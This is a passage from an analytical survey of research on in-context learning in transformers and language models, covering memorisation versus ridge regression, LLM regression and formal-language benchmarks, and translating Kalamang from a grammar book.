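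On new tasks, the best estimator is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ is the list of outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. With one-dimensional inputs, the formula reduces to $\sum x_j y_j / (\sum x_j^2 + \sigma^2)$. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian method, but its prior is the whole normal distribution instead of a list of $M$ vectors.

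A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, the new task has slope 2.4, and the prompt contains the points (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8). The noise variance is again 0.25.

For slope 1, the predictions are 1 and 2, the errors are 1.4 and 2.8, and the total squared error is 1.96 + 7.84 = 9.8. For slope 3, the predictions are 3 and 6, and the total squared error is 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8. The weights are $e^{-9.8/0.5} = e^{-19.6}$ and $e^{-1.8/0.5} = e^{-3.6}$. Slope 3 therefore outweighs slope 1 by $e^{16}$, or about 9 million to 1, and the memorising estimator gives 3.00. Ridge regression gives (1 × 2.4 + 2 × 4.8) / (1 + 4 + 0.25) = 12 / 5.25 = 2.29.

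| Points in the prompt | Memorising estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 2.4) | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8) | 3.00 | 2.29 |
| Both points, ten times each | 3.00 | 2.39 |

As data is added, ridge regression approaches the true slope of 2.4, while the memorising estimator puts more weight on 3, which is wrong but fits better than the other slope on its list. A test that only checks whether demonstrations change the model's answer would count both as in-context learning.

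### From memorising to ridge regression

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer behaved like the memorising estimator. It did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones, much as Xie and colleagues' models failed on concepts outside the five they were trained on. As $M$ grew, the transformer's performance on new tasks approached that of ridge regression, and matched it at a much smaller $M$ than the memorising estimator did.

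Raventós and colleagues then kept the number of training tasks, $M$, fixed and gave the transformer more training prompts per task. When $M$ was below a threshold somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ (16,384 and 32,768), the extra training strengthened memorisation. Above the threshold, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising estimator would have had a lower training error. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the transformer did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising estimator did poorly.

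Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was still looking up stored vectors, but imprecisely because there were too many to store exactly. They blurred the memorising estimator by replacing each stored vector with a small cloud, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred estimator, so it wasn't simply running an imprecise version of the lookup.

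They also tested whether models above the threshold had avoided memorising only because training stopped too early. They trained smaller transformers, whose threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for four times the original length. Below the threshold, the models first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorising. This turning point came later as the number of tasks, $M$, increased, roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$. Above the threshold, they found no turning point, and the models developed much like one that saw a new task in every prompt. This is fairly good evidence that what the models learn really changes at the threshold, but a longer run could still reveal a late turn towards memorising.

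The threshold rose from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ in 32. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training, lowered it. Making a small transformer deeper or wider raised it, so within that range of sizes, larger networks needed more varied training before they generalised.

### When the training tasks are dense

The experiment can distinguish the two estimators only while there are gaps between the training tasks. As $M$ grows, the sums in the memorising estimator approach integrals over the normal distribution that the tasks come from:

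$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} \;\to\; \frac{\int w\, e^{-E(w)/2\sigma^2}\, e^{-\lVert w \rVert^2/2}\, dw}{\int e^{-E(w)/2\sigma^2}\, e^{-\lVert w \rVert^2/2}\, dw}.$$

The two exponents add up to $-\left[E(w) + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\right]/2\sigma^2$. This is quadratic in $w$, so the whole expression is a bell curve, whose mean is at its peak. The peak is the $w$ that minimises $E(w) + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives the formula for ridge regression.

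In the one-dimensional example, suppose the training list held 1,000 slopes drawn from the standard normal distribution instead of just 1 and 3. About 29 of them would lie between 1.85 and 2.72, close enough to fit the two points well. Averaging those 29 would usually give an answer within 0.1 of ridge regression's 2.29. A model that had stored the 1,000 slopes would then give nearly the same answers as a model that could do regression, so testing their answers on such tasks would not distinguish them.

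With more dimensions, the list can hold more tasks before they become hard to tell apart. In Raventós and colleagues' setup, the 15 examples before the last prediction carry up to about 24 bits of information about $w$ on average, while picking one task from a list of $2^{15}$ takes 15 bits. By this rough count, the list would need well over $2^{24}$ tasks, or about 17 million, before some of them reliably matched a new $w$ as closely as the examples can determine it. The transformer came close to ridge regression with about $2^{15}$ tasks, roughly 500 times fewer than $2^{24}$.

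Looking inside the network is the obvious alternative when the answers agree, but what to look for is less obvious. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that try to read a given quantity from a model's internal state. They could recover $X^\top y$ from the middle layers of a transformer and the least-squares estimate of $w$ from later ones, which fits a model that computes a regression in stages. But a memorising estimator could use $X^\top y$ too, since

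$$E_i = \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\, w^{(i)} \cdot X^\top y + \lVert X w^{(i)} \rVert^2,$$

and when tasks are dense its final estimate is almost the same as that of ridge regression. Finding both quantities is therefore weaker evidence against lookup than it first appears. Removing a block of tasks from training and testing the model inside the gap would be more informative.

### A generalising phase before memorisation

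*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains the switch differently. Turnbull and Simon applied kernel regression to Raventós and colleagues' problem. Kernel regression predicts the answer to a new prompt from that prompt's similarity to training prompts. Its measure of similarity is fixed, so unlike a transformer, it can't learn new internal features. Kernel regression also fits simple patterns before complicated ones, which allowed Turnbull and Simon to calculate what it learns as the number of training prompts grows.

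It goes through three phases. It begins by predicting from the average of the training tasks. Next it learns a term proportional to

$$\sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}),$$

which works for new tasks as well as old ones. Finally it learns more complicated terms that pull its estimates towards particular training tasks, and its error on new tasks rises again. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalising on this problem is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

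The term learned in the middle phase is essentially the averaging method that Garg and colleagues used as a weak baseline, apart from its scale and a correction for the average task. It approaches ridge regression only when the examples far outnumber the dimensions. Turnbull and Simon show that it captures a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the generalising solution, where $L$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of dimensions. With 15 examples in 8 dimensions, that is about 63%. Kernel regression can therefore handle new tasks without learned features, but its method is much cruder than the one the transformers learned.

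Their account also implies that the number of training tasks matters less than their distribution. The later terms depend on how the list of tasks departs from a normal distribution, such as by being lopsided. Drawing more tasks reduces these departures, and so does choosing a few carefully. Turnbull and Simon picked four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from them and showed no sign of memorising them after a billion training prompts.

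Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks in 8 dimensions. All of them approached ridge regression at first. Those trained on ordinary random tasks then started to memorise. Memorisation started later when Turnbull and Simon reduced the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a normal one, and didn't start during training when they removed the relevant term entirely. Since every transformer was trained on the same number of tasks, this is strong evidence that the number of tasks alone doesn't determine whether a transformer memorises.

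An experiment with 256 tasks doesn't settle Turnbull and Simon's disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, who argue that underfitting is not the whole explanation. The disputed cases are transformers trained on tens of thousands of tasks, and 256 is far below that threshold. If Turnbull and Simon are right, those transformers would also memorise eventually, but perhaps only after far more training than anyone has given them. Both sides agree that below the threshold the same network can generalise early in training and memorise later, so the result of a test on new tasks depends on when the developer stopped training.

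### Tasks with zero prior probability

A Bayesian solver uses demonstrations only to multiply each task's prior probability, so a task with a prior of zero stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. The memorising estimator in the slope example has this limitation, since a slope of 2.4 is not on its list. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) start from this limitation in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* and develop a theory of tasks outside the *support* of pretraining, meaning the set of tasks with a prior above zero.

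Tong and colleagues show how a model could still do such a task, by breaking it into steps that are each within the support. For a plan with $K$ steps and $N$ demonstrations, the error is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k\right].$$

The first term is the risk of misidentifying step $k$, and it shrinks exponentially as demonstrations are added. The rate $\alpha_k$ depends on how well each demonstration distinguishes the right subtask from the alternatives. For example, "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they don't determine which rule to use for the United States. The second term, $\varepsilon_k$, is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one, and more demonstrations don't necessarily reduce it. The errors add up, so one unreliable step can make the whole plan fail.

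They illustrated this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on operations such as six-digit addition, then had it add seven-digit numbers by following a fixed plan. Its confidence was steadier across steps when the plan used only operations it had practised. A plan that included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps did worse than asking for the answer directly. Because the experimenters supplied both the plan and the practice, the experiment tests whether the model can reuse components. It doesn't show whether a model can find a suitable plan from demonstrations alone.

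The zero-probability argument applies to an ideal Bayesian solver, but real networks don't have to behave like one. In Raventós and colleagues' tests, each new weight vector had a prior probability of zero under the training list. Above the threshold, their transformers still learned it from the examples, with no plan or intermediate steps. So a model may be able to learn a task from a prompt even if the task was absent from its training data.

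### Why the results don't transfer automatically to web text

The transformers in the regression experiments were trained only to learn in context. Every training sequence was a list of examples of one rule, and training rewarded the network for working out that rule. Web pages seldom have this structure. The experiments show that a transformer can encode a learning algorithm and that ordinary training methods can find one, but they don't show that training on web text leads to the same result. Garg and colleagues leave open how far large language models learn in this way.

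Nobody can count the tasks in a web corpus either. Translating into French and translating into formal French could be one task or two, and web tasks have no known distribution like the normal distribution that the weight vectors came from. Without a list of tasks and a prior, nobody can compute what a memorising estimator would answer, so the main comparison in Raventós and colleagues' experiment can't be made. Their threshold is no guide either, since it changed with dimension, network size and weight decay even within linear regression. A web corpus may well contain both regimes, with some tasks repeated millions of times in nearly the same form and others belonging to large and varied families.

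The tasks in these experiments are also new only in their weight vector, which the model must infer from the prompt. It learned during training that the function is linear, how large the inputs typically are and how to fit the function. This counts as task learning by the lenient standard, which requires only a new rule, but not by the strict one. A language model given the same pairs of numbers as text would also have to read them as digits and recognise that the task is regression, but its training data would probably include textbooks that explain least squares.

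## Numerical functions and formal languages given to pretrained language models

Garg and colleagues trained their transformers only on regression. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave regression problems to 12 language models that their developers had not trained specifically for the task, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The models read the numbers as text and had to answer with a number, whereas in Wei and colleagues' test with lists of numbers, models only had to choose one of two labels.

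### Regression from pairs of numbers

A typical prompt held 50 demonstrations, such as one with −2.06 as "Feature 0" and −81.93 as "Output". The prompt then gave a new input, such as 1.62, and left its output blank. In this example the output is always the input times a constant of about 39.8, so the answer is about 64.5.

Vacareanu and colleagues used several kinds of function:

- Linear functions, some with irrelevant inputs mixed in.
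- Three nonlinear functions that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 1991 and that researchers often use as benchmarks.
- Five new nonlinear functions, such as a line with waves added: $y = x + 10\sin(5\pi x/100) + 10\cos(6\pi x/100)$.
- The outputs of neural networks with random weights.

Standard algorithms with default settings received the same examples as the language models. On linear functions with three inputs, only one of which mattered, the average error was 0.12 for linear regression, 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus and 2.26 for GPT-4. Two methods that combine many decision trees did worse, with errors of 2.58 for gradient boosting and 5.32 for random forests. These two are weak baselines here because they have to approximate a straight line with a series of steps. To specify the function, the prompt must supply about 15 bits of information, of which 1.6 identify the relevant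 input and 13.3 give its weight, a number between 0 and 100 with two decimal places.

Claude 3 Opus also beat all the standard methods except polynomial regression on Friedman's second function. On the line with waves, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The models did poorly on the random neural networks, and on two of these datasets at least one nearest-neighbour method beat Claude 3 Opus.

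To measure how quickly the models improved, Vacareanu and colleagues kept a running total of each model's errors as it was given more examples, and checked which of three curves fit the total best. If the total grows in proportion to $n$, the number of examples, the error on each new example is constant. If the total grows like $\sqrt{n}$, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is a fall of 55% between the 10th and 50th examples. If it grows like $\log n$, the error shrinks like $1/n$, a fall of 80% over the same range.

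For Claude 3 Opus, the logarithmic curve fitted best on the linear functions and the line with waves, and the square-root curve fitted best on two of Friedman's three functions. For Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, the straight line fitted best on every function except the line with waves. The best of the three curves may still fit badly, but in a separate test GPT-4 kept improving as the number of examples rose to 500.

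### Checks for familiar functions

A model could have seen Friedman's formulas in training, even when the inputs are new and random. Vacareanu and colleagues invented their five functions for this reason, and Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank of any method on them. They also tried telling the models which Friedman function had generated the data. On the second function, Claude 3 Opus's average error was 5.4 with the name and 6.4 without it. None of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the names didn't noticeably help the models recall anything.

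As a further check for contamination, Vacareanu and colleagues tested Falcon 40B, whose developers had published its training data. It beat random forests and gradient boosting on the simplest linear function. But they report no search of the training data, so the result is weak evidence about contamination.

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, object that the invented functions are too close to familiar ones, and that the line with waves is nearly a straight line. The objection is weak for this function, because the line $y = x$ differs from it by about 5 on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. Linear regression would have found a similar line, and the open model DBRX beat linear regression and every other standard method.

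A model could still do well by finding the closest inputs in the prompt and interpolating between their outputs, since 50 points between 0 and 100 are only about 2 apart. Vacareanu and colleagues compared the language models with 70 versions of nearest neighbours, some of which gave closer points more weight. The nine best methods were language models on all but one of the datasets in that comparison. The models are therefore unlikely to be using a simple nearest-neighbour lookup, but they could be using more sophisticated interpolation.

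### Real and neutral feature names

Column names can lead a model to use what it learned in training instead of the demonstrations. Suppose an invented country charges no tax on the first 15,000 of income, 20% on the next 35,000 and 40% on anything above 50,000. A prompt gives two examples, 30,000 → 3,000 and 40,000 → 5,000, and asks for the tax on 120,000, which is 35,000.

If the columns are called "Feature 1" and "Output", a reasonable solver will fit a line through the two points and answer 21,000. If they are called "income" and "income tax", a solver that has learned that tax rates usually rise with income will give a higher answer. A solver trained on this country's tax rates could answer 35,000 without any demonstrations.

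Nafar and colleagues tested this effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B with three real datasets. The models had to predict medical insurance costs from smoking status, body mass index and age; used-car prices from fuel economy, mileage and class of car; and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes from their grades and test scores. The prompts used up to three features and took four forms:

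- Real names with 10, 30 or 100 examples.
- Neutral names with the same examples.
- Real names with random numbers in place of the true outputs.
- Real names and no examples, but with the average output and its spread.

The models generally made smaller errors with real names than with neutral ones. The gap was large with 10 examples and had closed by 100. With 10 examples, the models given real names generally beat ridge regression and random forests trained on the same rows. The models did worst with random outputs, and adding more examples of these made their errors larger, so they were not relying on the names alone.

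To measure the benefit of names, Nafar and colleagues calculated how much they reduced the error on each item:

$$\text{knowledge effect} = \frac{\text{error with neutral names} - \text{error with real names}}{\text{error with neutral names}} \times 100.$$

In the tax example, the answer of 21,000 is wrong by 14,000. If real names moved the answer to 31,500, the error would fall to 3,500, a knowledge effect of 75%. The median effect was close to zero for admissions. Without examples, the models mostly did no better on that task than always answering the average, so they apparently knew little that could help.

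Neutral names are a useful control, but they leave the original numbers visible. One student in the admissions data has scores of 8.48, 311 and 104, which anyone familiar with graduate admissions might recognise as a grade average, a GRE score and a TOEFL score. Rescaling each column would hide this clue.

Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models recognised some of the raw numbers. When the features had neutral names, adding more of them improved predictions by amounts that didn't match their importance, except on the admissions data, which they consider the least likely to have been used in training. But this exception is weak evidence of contamination, because the three admissions features are strongly correlated, so the second and third add little information whether or not a model was trained on the data.

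### Rules for strings of symbols

*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023), by Bhattamishra and colleagues, studies discrete functions, whose inputs come from a limited set of symbols. According to Nafar and colleagues, the paper demonstrates that a language model's ability to learn in context lies in its intermediate layers and doesn't depend on its input and output modules.

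In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks with generated data. Most of the tasks can be described as deciding whether a string belongs to a *formal language*, a set of strings defined by exact rules. Each prompt contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 demonstrations, and the main results cover about 1.89 million predictions per model.

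The table shows average accuracy across models, in per cent, for the best-performing prompt style and number of demonstrations. The last column gives the best result from three standard algorithms, where de Wynter ran them.

| Task | What the model has to do | Best average | Demonstrations | Standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Decide whether a binary string has an even number of zeros | 80 | 100 | 95 |
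| Pattern matching | Decide whether a string contains "abcabb" | 94 | 50 | 87 |
| Reversal | Decide whether one half of a string reverses the other | 61 | 100 | 72 |
| Stack | Check the result of adding and removing symbols | 73 | 50 | 72 |
| Vending machine, check | Check a final balance | 81 | 10 | 84 |
| Maze, complete | Decide whether moves join two parts of a path | 77 | 100 | – |
| Maze, solve | Decide whether moves lead from start to exit | 63 | 50 | – |
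| Hamiltonian path | Decide whether a path visits each point of a network once | 89 | 100 | – |
| Vending machine, sum | Calculate the final balance | 16 | 5 | – |

De Wynter deliberately gave 5% of the items the wrong label, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%. The comparison with standard algorithms is uneven because the algorithms trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. Vacareanu and colleagues' comparison is fairer because every method had the same examples.

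### Parity step by step

One of de Wynter's parity strings is 00100100001001110010. It has 13 zeros, an odd number, so its label is 0. Changing any single digit adds or removes one zero and flips the label, so a model that copies the label of the most similar demonstration will do badly.

The plainest prompts for this task gave only strings and labels, so the model had to infer the rule. Other prompts also stated the rule, so the model only had to apply it. Replies could be at most three tokens long, except in chain-of-thought prompts, where the model writes out its reasoning. Under this limit, a model could know the rule and still fail because it couldn't count the zeros without writing anything down.

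Another version of the prompt replaced the description with random words. With 100 demonstrations, average accuracy on parity was still 80%, as high as with any other prompt. The demonstrations therefore gave the models enough information about the task to reach that score.

The models may not have used the parity rule itself. A small neural network with default settings reached 95% accuracy after training on 2,000 strings, the highest accuracy possible given the wrong labels. Parity is usually hard for ordinary networks to learn on strings of this length, about 18 digits, so the generated strings may contain a simpler pattern that predicts the label. Testing the models on pairs of strings that differ in one digit would show whether they use the parity rule.

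### More demonstrations and shifted test strings

De Wynter generated strings with random processes that move between states with set probabilities, and changed these probabilities by up to 0.20, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85 to shift the test strings away from the demonstrations. The paper summarises the effects as slopes. Judging by the reported spread of the scores, each slope is the average change in accuracy from one setting to the next, such as from 20 to 50 demonstrations or from a shift of 0.45 to 0.65. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

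| Prompt | Each increase in demonstrations | Each increase in shift |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | +8.3 | −0.4 |
| With a description | +4.4 | −0.5 |
| With a description and the rules as code | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| With an automatically improved description | +5.4 | −0.5 |
| With chain of thought | +3.3 | −1.4 |
| With random words as the description | +11 | −0.2 |

Learning the rules accounts for only part of the rise in accuracy with more demonstrations. De Wynter counted any reply in the wrong format as an error, and models given only two demonstrations and no description often made this kind of error. A control experiment gave GPT-4o random labels, which leave no rule to learn. Its accuracy with demonstrations alone still rose by 7.7 points per step, compared with 12.7 with real labels. Much of the ordinary learning curve may therefore come from models learning to reply with a valid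 label.

Another control is harder to interpret. GPT-4o did about as well when every demonstration had the same label, although such a prompt gives it no reason to use the other label. The paper's main text describes these labels as all negative, but its appendix describes them as all positive, so this condition needs checking before anyone relies on it.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but not a robust form of it, because accuracy falls as the test strings differ more from the demonstrations. This conclusion rests on a demanding criterion adapted from *probably approximately correct* learning, a framework in which a learner must, with high probability, keep its error below a chosen limit. The usual version draws training and test items from the same distribution, which can be any distribution, while de Wynter also requires success when the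 training and test distributions differ. The standard algorithms also lost accuracy on shifted strings in every task they were tested on except parity.

The average losses are small. Four steps at −0.5 points each lower accuracy by 2 points, and accuracy with chain of thought falls by about 6. These averages include prompts with few demonstrations, where models had little accuracy to lose, so they may understate the harm to a model that had learned the task. But the shift made many strings longer. The average reversal string grew from 86 to 567 characters, which makes the task harder even for a solver that knows the rule.

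Length may also explain why chain of thought suffered most. In the pattern-matching prompts, the model had to write at least a sentence about each character, which takes roughly 20 tokens. The limit of 1,024 tokens was therefore enough for about 50 characters. The average string grew from 40 characters to 179, so a model that followed the method would run out of tokens before answering. When de Wynter left out invalid replies, chain of thought's sensitivity to the shift became hard to see, which fits this explanation.

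### New items from familiar families

As with the random-token patterns, generating the items at random makes them new but doesn't make the type of task new. Parity, stacks and string reversal are standard computer science exercises, so a model may use the demonstrations to select a rule it already knows.

A model that predicts the labels of 18-digit binary strings better than chance after 100 demonstrations must favor certain rules over others. There are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ such strings, so an arbitrary rule that labels each one 0 or 1 takes 262,144 bits to specify. A hundred labels carry at most 100 bits, and they don't help any solver predict the remaining labels of an arbitrary rule.

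Several checks can narrow down what a model learned from the prompt. Comparing its learning curve with the curve for random labels shows how much of the rise comes from learning the format. Neutral names remove knowledge tied to words, and shifted inputs can expose a shortcut that works only near the demonstrations, provided the new inputs are not longer or harder than the old ones. Training a standard algorithm on the same examples shows how much can be learned from them without pretraining. If the experimenter knows the distribution the functions came from, the strictest comparison is with the exact Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the best possible use of the examples.

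None of these checks can show that a family of functions was absent from training. The models did poorly on random neural networks, perhaps because the models depend on familiar formulas, or perhaps just because these networks are harder to learn from 50 examples.

### Reasoning models and access to code

The models in these three studies all date from 2023 or 2024, and none was a reasoning model. De Wynter excluded reasoning models and conjectures that they would score higher but remain inconsistent across tasks and sensitive to shifts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning-oriented models with many worked chains of thought in the prompt. It reports that the usual rules for prompts with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations don't carry over to reasoning tasks, so de Wynter's learning curves may not either.

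Being able to run code would change these tests more fundamentally. Without the instruction to give only a number, Claude 3 Opus sometimes output explanations with its answers, which Vacareanu and colleagues checked. On the line with waves, the explanation described fitting a straight line, and the answer was 40.69. A line fitted to the data has a different slope and intercept, and the true answer was 30.86. With the instruction to give only a number, the same model output 30.91. In another case, the response included code for a linear regression, but running the code gave a very different result from the answer in the response.

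A model with a code tool could run the regression and report the result. The model would still have to choose a suitable method, but the software would find the weights. Comparing the model with a standard algorithm would then reveal little, because the model could run that algorithm.

On parity, a model with a code tool could write a one-line program to count zeros, check it against the 100 demonstrations and apply it to a string of any length. The test would then measure only whether the model can think of the right rule, because the program would do the counting. In de Wynter's prompts with the rules as code, the models could read the code but not run it, and they did about as well as with the description alone.

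## Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Unlike linear regression or parity, a language that hardly anyone has written in is unlikely to be familiar to a model from training. Kalamang is a Papuan language with about 130 speakers, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands in eastern Indonesia. The linguist Eline Visser published a Kalamang dictionary online in 2020 and a grammar of more than 500 pages in 2022.

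Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark from this work, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). A model has to translate between English and Kalamang using the grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of translated sentences. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) write in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that Tanzer and colleagues claimed language models can learn to translate Kalamang with only the grammar book in the prompt.

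The prompt has to supply much more information here than in most of the earlier tests. The test sentences contain 374 different Kalamang words. Choosing each word's meaning from a list of 3,813 entries takes about 11.9 bits, so all of them together take roughly 4,450 bits. The map of 16 words on a grid takes 41 bits. Names and words borrowed from Indonesian reduce the Kalamang total somewhat.

### Gemini 1.5 and a person with the same book

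Google used the benchmark in 2024 to present Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt could hold a million tokens, enough for the whole grammar. Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that it learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same material. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's argument, from its technical report, that the model must rely on the prompt because Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web.

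The blog post *the one and a half gemini* quotes a statement by Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, that gives the scores. Gemini scored 58.3 for translation into Kalamang, the person 57.0, and the best earlier model 45.8. Dean wrote that Gemini's translations were almost random without the Kalamang materials.

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) nevertheless say in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that Gemini failed to match the human baseline. In Dean's figures, Gemini scored 1.3 points above that baseline when translating into Kalamang, but a lead that small on about 50 short sentences doesn't show which did better.

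The human baseline is also an imprecise standard. The translator did not speak Kalamang and, as Aycock and colleagues point out, may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. For Google's report, the same person rated both the model's translations and their own.

### How chrF and chrF++ work

Dean's scores use chrF, which compares the short character sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation. Let $P$ be the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation, both averaged over sequences of one to six characters. With the usual setting, which gives more weight to $R$, the score is

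$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

A related score, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Aycock and colleagues used it because it takes word order into account.

A translation can score high on both chrF and chrF++ even if it reverses the meaning. One of the grammar's example sentences means "The dog has bitten the fish". The translation "The fish has bitten the dog" would contain all the correct words and four of the five adjacent word pairs. It would score 83 on chrF and 85 on chrF++, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

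In Kalamang, the sentence is *bal se sorat koraru*. The ending *-at* on *sor*, "fish", marks it as the object, the one that was bitten. A solver with all the vocabulary but not this rule could reverse who bit whom and lose only 15 points.

### Examples and explanations in separate prompts

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helps. They split it into examples (translated sentences and word pairs), which make up less than 20% of the text, and explanations. Most of the example sentences come with a *gloss*, a label for each part of the sentence, such as "fish=OBJ" for *sor=at*.

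They gave these prompts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and combined the benchmark's two test sets into a single set of 100 sentences. The table shows the chrF++ scores.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
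| Example sentences without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five similar example sentences per word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The large gap between the first two rows is good evidence that most of the useful knowledge came from the prompt. A model can score 11 without knowing any Kalamang, because names and loanwords look the same in both languages. Without any material, Gemini got only the loanword "fiber" and a person's name right in a test sentence about two fibreglass boats.

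Training still influenced the translations made with the book. In one sentence, Gemini with the whole book translated *Camat*, a person's name, as "District Officer", the word's meaning in Indonesian.

The no-material baseline can't show whether the model learned rules or matched examples. The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English, but the whole book scored 3.6 points more for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues' headline figure for the benefit of explanations is only 0.7 points because they compared the whole book with a cleaned-up set of glossed sentences, which scored 33.7.

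The explanations-only prompt does not test the grammar rules alone, because it still contains 35% of the Kalamang words in the test set, which could account for part of its score. The split also removed the examples that the explanations refer to. One passage says that *lenget*, "villager", becomes *lenget=at* at the end of an object phrase, "as in (17)", but example 17 is missing.

Similarly, a model given the examples-only prompt could work out the rule for *-at* by comparing glossed sentences, without reading an explanation of it. Adding glosses to the example sentences raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7. The glosses show both which word is the object and which word means "fish", so the gain could come from either kind of information.

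The best evidence that Gemini was matching examples comes from the prompt with five similar sentences per word. This prompt drew on the same sentences as the 15,600-token prompt, but Gemini scored 12.3 points higher translating into Kalamang with the relevant examples already selected. But a better selection would also help a model that was working out rules.

### Does vocabulary explain the scores?

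Aycock and colleagues attribute the whole book's 3.6-point advantage to vocabulary. They measured each prompt's coverage, the share of distinct words in the reference translations that also appear in the prompt. Across 17 settings, coverage correlated with chrF++ at 0.92 for translation into Kalamang and 0.93 for translation into English. They conclude that the book's explanations give no significant advantage beyond the extra words they contain.

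Refitting the line to their published figures for translation into Kalamang gives

$$\text{chrF++} \approx 14.4 + 0.37 \times \text{coverage in per cent}.$$

The whole book covers 45.7% of the words and the examples cover 41.4%, so the regression line predicts a gain of 1.6 points, less than half the actual gain. The remaining 2 points are well within the scatter of about 4 points around the line, so the regression can't show whether the explanations helped slightly.

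The correlation also depends heavily on three settings with zero coverage, falling from 0.92 to about 0.76 without them. Coverage can't explain the benefit of selecting similar sentences either, since the selected sentences and the full set both cover 46.3% of the words.

The regression for translation into English is harder to interpret because it counts English words, which the model already knows. The counts are also inconsistent, since Aycock and colleagues assign 0% coverage to a 68,000-token English text about grammatical features, which must contain common words like "the" and "is".

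Vocabulary is likely to matter most on this test. If the grammar's main features amount to about 100 yes-or-no choices, they carry at most 100 bits of information, far fewer than the meanings of 374 words. The specific endings and their uses would add more, but if a solver knows the words and guesses the grammar sensibly, its translation will already share most of its text with the reference.

### A fine-tuned model and two better-known languages

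Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's example sentences without its explanations. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, well below Gemini's 34.4. With 400 more training pairs, its scores rose to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English. Sentence pairs are therefore enough to reach Gemini's score into Kalamang, but NLLB learned from them through fine-tuning, not in context, and Gemini may have reached its score in another way.

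Aycock and colleagues repeated the split with Nepali and Guarani, which allowed them to use a much larger test set of 1,012 sentences. The Nepali grammar changed Gemini's scores by less than a point. The whole Guarani grammar lowered its score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone lowered it only to 25.8. These results show that a long grammar can make translation worse, but they are weaker evidence about learning a new language from a prompt, because Gemini had already learned some of both languages.

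### Judging sentences and labelling words

The 68,000-token text that Aycock and colleagues counted as having no coverage describes typological features, the properties linguists use to compare languages. It comes from the Grambank database and records, for example, that English has definite articles and Kalamang does not. Aycock and colleagues used it in place of the book's explanations. Combined with the examples, it made little difference to translation, with scores of 31.4 into Kalamang and 35.2 into English.

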